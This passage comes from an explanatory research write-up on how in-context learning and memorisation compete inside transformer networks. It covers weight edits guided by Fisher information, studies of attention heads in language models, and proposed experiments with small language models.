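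Bernstein and colleagues then edited the trained weights using the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the output. Directions of change that matter for many inputs tend to rank higher on this measure than those that matter for only a few. They kept the highest-ranking directions in one component at a time and removed the rest.

Making this edit to the MLP in the second block improved performance on new rules and worsened it on the training rules. It recovered about half of the performance on new rules that the network had lost since its peak earlier in training. The same edit to the attention layer in that block worsened performance on both. Much of the memorised information therefore seems to be in the MLP, where it interferes with a general mechanism that is still partly intact. Bernstein and colleagues note that earlier studies, including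 Singh and colleagues' 2023 work, had also linked memorisation to the MLPs.

ICL seems to disappear more completely from the coopetition paper's network, which has no MLPs and loses the previous-token attention that ICL needs. In a larger transformer, ICL could fade because the memory-based strategy takes over attention heads that ICL needs, or because that strategy develops in the MLPs and overrides ICL's answer.

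Singh and colleagues' 12-layer networks would be a good place to distinguish these possibilities. If editing the MLPs after ICL had faded restored high accuracy on the ICL test, the induction circuit must have survived. If accuracy stayed low, the next step would be to check whether earlier layers had stopped attending to the previous token. Bernstein and colleagues caution that the separation they observe between layers may change qualitatively in larger models. Their method also ignores interactions between layers.

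### Evidence from language models

Research on large language models distinguishes *task recognition*, in which the examples in a prompt help the model identify a task it already knows, from *task learning*, in which the model works out a new rule from the examples. Given a prompt of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model could use the examples only to see which labels are allowed and then judge the next review from what it already knows. If the prompt swapped the two labels, the model would have to learn the new rule from the examples.

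Task recognition resembles CIWL, and Singh and colleagues suggest that CIWL may help explain it. They also suggest that the components CIWL shares with ICL may make the two abilities less separate than researchers had thought. This is an analogy between behaviours. Their experiments don't include a language model, and recognising a task such as sentiment classification may involve much more than matching an item with a stored label.

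Singh and colleagues cite two studies of larger models as related evidence. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang et al., 2024) tracks task recognition and task learning during training. Singh and colleagues describe it as work on the trade-off between strategies, with a focus on competition. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examines individual attention heads, some of which start as induction heads and later take on a different role.

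Competition for the same components could explain a trade-off between two abilities, but there are other possible explanations. Nguyen and Reddy's model produces a trade-off between independent circuits, and Wurgaft and colleagues' formula produces one without specifying any circuits. Measuring the accuracy of the two abilities over time isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A simultaneous rise in both abilities wouldn't be evidence of cooperation either, since general improvements in a model's handling of language could help both.

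Changes in a head's role are closer to what happened in the coopetition network. However, a test of a head's behaviour doesn't show whether the head itself has changed, because the cause may be a change in an earlier layer, as in that network.

The direction of influence also differs. If an early induction head provides the starting point for a later mechanism, the earlier strategy has influenced the later one. Singh and colleagues describe this *path dependence* as complementary to their own result, and say that Yin and Steinhardt found correlates of it in language models. Singh and colleagues claim the reverse, that the later strategy influences the earlier one. Observing heads as they change can't establish this, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the later strategy.

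Researchers could get better evidence by training small language models. They could first train one on text in which many words are randomly given new meanings in each document, so that the model has to rely on context, and see whether its induction heads form more slowly than on ordinary text. They could then train another model on the altered text with its later layers fixed at the weights of a model trained on ordinary text. If the induction heads now formed quickly, the later layers would contain something that ICL could reuse.

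To find out whether a memory-based strategy had produced it, they would also need later layers from a model that had never used ICL. Such layers are much harder to get with language than with images and labels, because almost any text contains repeated words and phrases that an induction head helps predict.
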